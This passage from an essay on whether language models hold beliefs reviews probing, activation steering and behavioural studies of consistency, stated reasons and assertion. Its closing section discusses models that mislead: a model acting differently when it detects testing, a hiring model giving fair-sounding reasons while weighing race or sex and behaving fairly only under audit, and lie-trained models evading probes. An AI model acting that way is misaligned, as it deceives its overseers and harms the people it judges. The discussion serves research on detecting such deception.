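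A more thorough edit can rule out some of these explanations. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The best way to predict such a sequence is to track the probability of each hidden state, given the sequence so far. Statisticians call these probabilities a belief, although they need not be a belief in the philosopher's sense. In the model OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read these probabilities accurately, but intervening on them failed entirely. Even swapping the whole residual stream at the chosen place, which includes anything the probe might have missed, did not have the expected effect. The probe's direction therefore does not explain the failure, though the model might still have computed the same probabilities elsewhere. Similarly, in the early layers of another model, the probabilities were already decodable but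 swaps did not yet work.

Given these results, a good experiment needs several comparisons. An edit of the same size in a random direction shows how much damage any edit of that size would do. Varying the strength of the edit shows whether the effect grows steadily, as Genadi and colleagues found for attention heads but not for whole layers. Testing the direction on new texts reduces the chance that it works only because of quirks in the texts used to find it. Even a direction that passed all these tests might not be a belief, because a model can rely on a state for many other purposes.

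### Using a state as a belief

As *Use and usability* points out, scientists know that the frog's prey detector controls how the frog catches prey, but they still disagree about the detector's content. To support a claim about content, an intervention must produce the particular effects that a state with that content should have. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a corresponding method for ordinary psychological states, in which researchers list a belief's characteristic functions and test whether the candidate state performs them.

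Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate how to test this with a user who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If it relies on its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", pushing that state towards falsehood should make it recommend the newspaper, which offers at least some protection. In a companion example, someone wants the cheaper of two record players, which cost $50 and $75. After the state for "75 is bigger than 50" is pushed towards falsehood, the model recommends the $75 player and calls it cheaper.

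This is a stronger test than asking whether the sentence about umbrellas is true. A belief should affect every task for which it is relevant, and the effect should depend on what the person wants. We can compare a real change of belief with two simpler changes that an edit might make:

| Request | Before the edit | Belief about umbrellas reversed | Only "true" and "false" answers reversed | Model made reluctant to recommend umbrellas |
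|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do umbrellas help keep people dry? | true | false | false | true |
| I want to stay dry. Umbrella, newspaper or apple? | umbrella | newspaper | umbrella | newspaper |
| I want my rival to get wet. Which should I lend them? | apple | umbrella or apple | apple | apple |

Asking only the first question would not distinguish a reversed belief from a reversed way of answering. Adding the second question would rule out a reversed way of answering, but the model could still be merely reluctant to recommend umbrellas. The third request separates that reluctance from a reversed belief, because someone who thinks umbrellas don't work has no reason to keep one from a rival. The model should also keep its other views, such as that rain is wet and that an apple gives no shelter. If those changed too, the edit would have caused general confusion.

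Such a test is difficult because activations last only as long as the computation, and the person asking for advice never says that umbrellas keep people dry. Researchers could put that sentence at the start of the prompt and edit the activations at its full stop. But the model could still use information about umbrellas stored in its weights and give the usual advice. That result would show that the model did not need to represent the sentence as true to give the advice, not that it had no belief about umbrellas. It would be useful to compare the effect of the edit with the effect of stating in the prompt that umbrellas do not keep people dry.

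Slocum and colleagues' oven test was the right kind of test, since their models used the false baking temperature in code as well as in answers. This is good evidence that the models relied on the false fact. But training on thousands of documents changes a model in many ways at once, so the test is not good evidence that they relied on the particular state that the truth probe detected.

Researchers also have to choose behaviour that the belief ought to affect. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) examines whether isolating a model's belief about whether it can solve a problem could let us control how well it solves problems. The paper reports that this idea leads to a paradox, based on work with Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 models on reasoning problems of controlled length. Even if the isolated state is a belief, we should not expect this kind of control to work. A student who becomes convinced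 that a problem is solvable may keep trying for longer, but the conviction does not teach them how to solve it. A better test would be whether editing the state changes when the model gives up.

### Taking back an answer

Of existing experiments, Yang and Jia's work on models that retract their mistakes may come closest to meeting this demand. They showed that probe readings predicted retraction, and they also changed the readings. They found a direction by subtracting averages, using 800 examples from each of three sets of quiz questions. They then added or subtracted this direction at the last token of a new answer, such as "Hillary Clinton", and let the model continue without further editing.

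In all three models, steering towards "incorrect" raised the retraction rate above 70%, and steering towards "correct" reduced it almost to zero, although the steering direction came from data unrelated to retraction. Models steered towards "incorrect" were also less likely to stop after the name. They often added the person's birthplace or profession, which could reveal a conflict, and they attended more to the answer. Yang and Jia also steered Llama 3.1 8B after it made a mistake in a mathematics problem, and in 20% of these cases it retracted the mistake and reached the right answer.

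The steered models did more than reverse a "true" or "false". They checked their answers and took them back if necessary, much as a person does after coming to doubt what they have just said. They also took back correct answers, as they should if the steering made them doubt their answers and didn't just improve their memory. A general state of hesitation might have similar effects, although Yang and Jia found that a model's uncertainty was a much weaker predictor of retraction. They also chose the strength and location of the steering by hand to make it effective, so the 70% measures what the direction can do under well-chosen settings. They did not vary the model's goal. A model whose job was to defend its answer no matter what should respond to the same doubt by arguing harder, not by retracting.

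A direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones is easy to misdescribe. Yang and Jia and *Inference-Time Intervention* both find such directions, but adding them had different effects. Adding Yang and Jia's direction made models stand by whatever they had said, including falsehoods, as we would expect if it represents "this answer is right". Adding the directions from *Inference-Time Intervention* throughout generation made answers more truthful. If those directions also represented "this answer is right", adding them should have made the model more likely to stand by its errors. They may instead affect the model's tendency to answer truthfully, which is closer to a goal than to a belief. This is only a possible explanation, because the methods also edit different parts of the model at different times. But we can't tell which description is correct from the word "truth" in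 a direction's name.

### All four standards together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads. The results differed by standard:

- *Accuracy* was strong in large models, whose activations distinguished true from false sentences well.
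- *Use* also received support, because steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour.
- *Coherence*, which they measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, was moderate.
- *Uniformity* depended on the training data. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects.

Mendozza and Søgaard's results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, which fits Genadi and colleagues' finding that heads are the best place to steer. Mendozza and Søgaard also steered along the directions their probes had found, which is a strength because accurate probes can give ineffective directions. To count as a belief, a single state has to meet all the standards, so it would not be enough to find one state that is accurate and another that the model uses.

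Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support the view that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, and minimal functionalism requires only a small part of that role. A state that tracks truth and reliably affects behaviour may therefore count as a belief on this account.

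Reliable steering is not enough to pass the umbrella test, because a direction that reversed only the model's verdicts, or made it more agreeable, would also change its behaviour reliably. To pass the test, steering would have to change the advice that follows from a particular proposition, in a way that depends on the asker's goal. Reliable steering makes it much less likely that the truth reading goes unused, like BERT's phrase boundaries, but it leaves open whether the model uses the reading as a belief or in some simpler way.

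The stronger test is harder to pass because a model's readings are only moderately coherent. Suppose its readings for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and "people without umbrellas get wetter in the rain" are loosely connected. Pushing the first towards falsehood would then leave the second unchanged, and the model could still rely on the second to recommend an umbrella.

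## Evidence from behaviour: belief without looking inside

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its actions, given suitable desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that this requires no particular internal counterpart of a belief. Interpretationists therefore reject the assumption, made by researchers who train probes and edit activations, that if a model has beliefs, they will be found somewhere in its internal states. Schwitzgebel gives the extreme example of a block of solid balsa wood. No real block could behave like a person, but if one always acted and reacted like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous, then on this kind of view it would believe that they are hideous, despite its missing inner parts.

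Schwitzgebel, who would also require conscious experience, defends this general approach partly on practical grounds. We care what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because we want to know what she would wear, buy and say about ours. If an alien with a very different brain had all the same reactions, we would want one word for what they share. By that reasoning, a researcher who finds no uniform truth direction in a model has learned something about how the model works, but not whether it has beliefs.

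*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises the more practical objection that methods for matching internal states to beliefs are too fragile, and argues that researchers should ground them in behaviour. This objection has some merit, since accurate probes can give directions that are useless for steering, and an edit can open a pathway that the model otherwise never uses.

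### Reasons to distrust behaviour, and how they have aged

Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside language models because the behavioural evidence seemed poor in 2024. Decision theorists can work out a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences among options, but it was not clear that language models had preferences. Models did not plan far ahead and could do little except output text. Nobody could pay them for honest forecasts. They also lacked the shared evolutionary and cultural history that helps people interpret each other.

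The point about planning has weakened the most, because many models now work as agents that write and run programs, use other software and revise their plans over many steps. An observer can compare an agent's statements about a file with what it then does to the file. The point about preferences still partly holds, but researchers can work around it by stating the goal and the payoffs in the prompt, if the model adopts them. The points about payment and shared history still hold.

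Herrmann and Levinstein also mention that every conversation with a language model starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. This helps in studying behaviour as much as in studying activations. If a psychologist asks someone sixteen questions about the same patient, the person will probably try to keep the answers consistent. A researcher can ask a model each question in a separate conversation, so that no answer can influence another.

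### One hidden number per case

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had an unknown fact that was either so or not:

- *Kidney screening.* Does this patient, described by age, blood pressure and so on, have chronic kidney disease?
- *Werewolf.* In this party game, most players try to identify the hidden werewolves among them. Given the transcript so far, is a certain player a werewolf?
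- *Survey experiments.* Did people shown one version of a survey's materials score higher on average than people shown the other?

Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely the fact was, as a number, a rating or a range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision and specified when to say yes. Four of these gave a minimum probability, four offered a bet, and four stated how bad the two possible mistakes were relative to each other.

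These twelve questions come in matched sets, and the questions in each set should get the same answer. Suppose a bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet's average return is 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 20%. The answer should therefore be the same whether the question offers this bet, gives an instruction to screen at 20% or more, or says that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

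Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For every yes-or-no question, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*), with *b* > 0,

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. In words, the higher the model's degree of belief, the likelier it is to say yes. The numbers *a* and *b*, which each question has for itself, determine where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. If *a* is 2.77 and *b* is 2, the model is equally likely to say yes or no at *z* = 0.2. It says yes 16% of the time at *z* = 0.1 and 88% of the time at *z* = 0.4. A larger *b* with the same switching point would make it say almost always no at 0.1 and almost always yes at 0.4. When a question asks for a probability, the formula assumes that the answers scatter around *z*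 itself, which ties the hidden scale to ordinary probabilities.

They held out a fifth of the cases and estimated *a* and *b* from the rest. For each held-out case, they inferred *z* from the model's answers to some questions and used it to predict its answers to the others. They predicted the thirteen decisions from the answers to the three likelihood questions, and the likelihood answers from the decisions.

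### Why the formula has to be rigid

If Smolin and Wilder had allowed any relation between *z* and the answers, any set of answers would have passed their test. Suppose a model answers thirteen yes-or-no questions at random. We could write each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and make the answers the digits of one number, such as 0.1011000101110. If each digit determined the answer to its own question, this number would account for all thirteen answers, but it would be a list of the answers and not a degree of belief. Their formula excludes this because a higher *z* must make "yes" more likely on every question.

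Wilder argues in an essay on the psychology of language models that being predictable is not enough for having beliefs, and that we can make sense of any behaviour if we attribute strange enough beliefs and desires. For instance, if a man who wants to stay dry walks out into the rain without an umbrella, we could say he believes that rain is dry. So an interpreter needs some standard for what a rational agent would believe and do, even though people never fully meet it.

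Smolin and Wilder tried loosening the restriction by giving each case two hidden numbers and, separately, by using a more flexible curve for each question. Neither change detectably improved the predictions.

### How well one number predicts

The predictions were scored by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that they put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability. The strongest models nearly followed a rule of saying yes whenever *z* passed a fixed point, while the weakest models' answers rose only loosely with *z*.

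In these tests, the researchers already knew how the model answered each kind of question on other cases. To see whether the belief would carry over to unfamiliar questions, they used a single formula for all twelve decisions with stated conditions:

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *a* + *b* · [logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)].

Here *t* is the threshold that the instruction implies, such as 0.2 for the bet above, and *a* and *b* no longer depend on the question. They fitted the formula to two of the three framings and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and then with framings and domains together. For the most capable models, the ranking stayed nearly perfect and the formula explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for less capable models became much worse, partly because these models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. This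 difference could also be a form of risk aversion.

For the best models, *z*, the single number they gave when asked for a probability, had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined, so asking them directly works well. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether *z* left out any information the model had. If it did, patients the model chose to screen would be more likely to be ill than other patients with the same *z*. For highly capable models, this remaining link between screening and illness was small, below 5% on their relative measure.

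This is the best evidence so far that attributing beliefs to strong models is useful. The design also meets part of the demand behind the umbrella test, because it varies the goal while keeping the case the same, and the decisions change as they should. But each prompt contained the full case and told the model to reason before answering. A model that works out a fresh estimate from the patient's age and history each time will be consistent, much as Potash's models could be coherent by calculating correctly. A hospital's risk calculator that compared a computed probability with a threshold would pass perfectly. Dennett, who credited a chess computer with beliefs, might accept that the calculator has them too. Anyone who finds that absurd will want evidence that this test can't supply. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe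 anything. They also tested only single decisions, not long tasks.

### Reasons that models give

Strong models' stated probabilities agree well with their decisions, but models' stated reasons fit their choices less well. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four fairly small models choose between pairs of options, with and without extended reasoning. In one theme, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither drug was better on everything. The model had to pick the drug that would best improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the attribute that mattered most.

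Researchers estimated a weight for each attribute from each model's choices on 400 problems. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, and drug A is two levels better than the alternative on efficacy but one level worse on safety. Efficacy then contributes 3 in favour of A and safety 1 against it, so the formula predicts that the model will choose A, with efficacy as the deciding attribute.

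On 100 new problems per theme, the weights predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time, but the attribute that the model named as its reason matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches were near ties. The named attribute and the inferred driver differed in 42% of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11% where those contributions were furthest apart. But near ties don't explain every mismatch. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases of disagreement and deleted one attribute from the descriptions. Deleting the inferred driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute it had named. The models were not naming attributes at random. They almost never gave the thickness of the border on the drug's label as their reason when it was one of the attributes.

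They call this pattern "superficial belief", meaning a weak tendency that holds within one kind of decision. On Schwitzgebel's account, what a believer says and what it chooses are both part of the pattern that makes up the belief. A model that says safety matters most but chooses by efficacy is then an in-between case, neither clearly believing that safety matters most nor clearly believing that it doesn't. The gap varied a lot between models. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named the inferred driver 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the theme, while the reasoning version of Ministral 3 did so only 42% to 46% of the time. Like Smolin and Wilder's results, this suggests that the gap may narrow as models improve, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

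### Asserting what one does not believe

Inferring a model's beliefs from its statements also assumes that its statements are tied to belief as ours are. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though it may well be true, since it often rains without our knowing. This is because people who assert something present themselves as believing it.

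Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise that it is odd to assert something and then deny believing it. They asked the models to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely made such a statement, and to judge whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted these statements more often than plain contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do. Rewording the statements did not make them more acceptable. But when Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet at a teacher's request and added that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose by 53 points for models that reasoned first and 40 for models that didn't. In the same setting, acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

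So far, the models seem to understand that asserting commits a speaker to a belief and reading aloud does not. Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. In one situation, she has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but does not believe it. Most of the models judged that she would say the skywalk is *not* safe, and would not say that it is safe but she doesn't believe it. Yet when given that second sentence, the same models judged that she might be in this situation. Their interpretation of the sentence did not follow from their own predictions of what she would say. Some models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the paradox instead of reasoning about Robin.

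Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and larger models than those tested might do better. The study also concerns how models judge Robin's assertions, not whether their own assertions express beliefs. Still, it is a warning that a model can give the right verdict about belief because it has read about belief. The worksheet is also relevant to role-play, because a model playing a medieval physician is, like Robin, reading out lines that don't commit it to anything. We need to know who, if anyone, is speaking before we can decide which of a model's sentences are assertions.

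### Who does the believing?

David Chalmers separates this question from whether the belief is genuine. In his terminology, a system has a *quasi-belief* that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer that it is raining. Interpretationists would say that this is all there is to belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term without taking a side, much as Schwitzgebel uses "belief*". He admits that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose map lets us interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape.

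Something must have the quasi-beliefs, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | the weights and architecture | behaves very differently in different conversations, and does not change during any of them |
| The physical instance | the hardware running the model | one conversation can move between data centres, and one machine serves many conversations |
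| The virtual instance | the model as it runs in one conversation | a service may switch models partway through |
| The thread | the series of instances that take over a conversation from one another | a single believer may be spread over several models |
| The persona | a character that the model takes on | the character can change within a conversation |

Chalmers favours the thread. Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing on the list persists through a conversation, because all that passes from one step to the next is the transcript and a similarity in the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this overlooks how attention works. As the model processes each token, it stores information that it can use directly when processing later tokens, so a later step draws on how the model interpreted the earlier words as well as on the words themselves. They conclude that the virtual instance is a serious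 candidate, as are two kinds of persona: the character within one conversation, and the character across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. The second kind fits the evidence that narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, can bring out a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations.

Congdon objects that if one instruction to act as a villain reverses a model's quasi-beliefs, we are describing a prediction about the context, not a psychological state. Schwitzgebel's remarks about method actors suggest a reply. An actor preparing to play a lover of plaid dungarees may stop mocking them for a while, but the role only masks the disposition to mock them, which returns when the role ends. Ordinary role-play by models seems similar, since the models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained to play past characters usually dropped the characters' mistakes when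 challenged. More thorough training changed what the models would defend, and in those cases it is harder to say that an old belief is merely masked.

Whether a model counts as coherent depends on what we treat as the believer, because conflicting answers in two conversations are a contradiction only if the same believer gave both. But we could make any system count as coherent by assigning each answer to a different believer, which would teach us nothing about it. Interpretationists therefore look for believers whose behaviour we can predict from a simple, coherent set of attitudes, without dividing the system more finely than necessary.

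Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the passages. A model's answers after one passage helped to predict its decisions after another, but they generally predicted its decisions after the same passage better. The weights thus seem to set a general leaning, which varies with the reasoning in each conversation.

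### When a model has reason to mislead

An interpreter infers beliefs and desires together, and different pairs can explain the same actions. In Werewolf, for example, a player who is a werewolf knows that Jamie is a villager, but may argue all day that Jamie is suspicious and then vote to eliminate Jamie. An observer who assumed that this player wanted to catch the werewolves would infer a high *z* for "Jamie is a werewolf", and would still predict the next vote very well. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by asking their questions from the viewpoint of players who were not werewolves.

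Interpretationists can answer that they mean all of a system's behaviour, including what it would do in other circumstances. The werewolf's vote at night, when only the other werewolves take part, reveals the deception. That is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an observer who sees only the daytime. If a model can tell when researchers are testing it, they may be unable to stage the circumstances that would reveal a deception. Coherent answers don't rule out pretence, because a capable model could pretend consistently, and its sixteen answers would fit a single false *z*. Nothing suggests that the models misled anyone about kidney disease. The worry arises when researchers ask about subjects on which a model might have something to gain, such as its own abilities.

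Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that interviews job candidates and gives fair-sounding reasons for its recommendations, but bases them on race or sex. Freedman and Toni's method could catch this from behaviour alone, because the weights it infers from many recommendations would show the influence of race or sex. But if the model made fair recommendations whenever it suspected an audit, the method would miss the bias. An internal measurement would be most useful in this case, but also hardest to trust, because the probes in *Did You Lie?* were much less accurate on models that had learned to lie through training.
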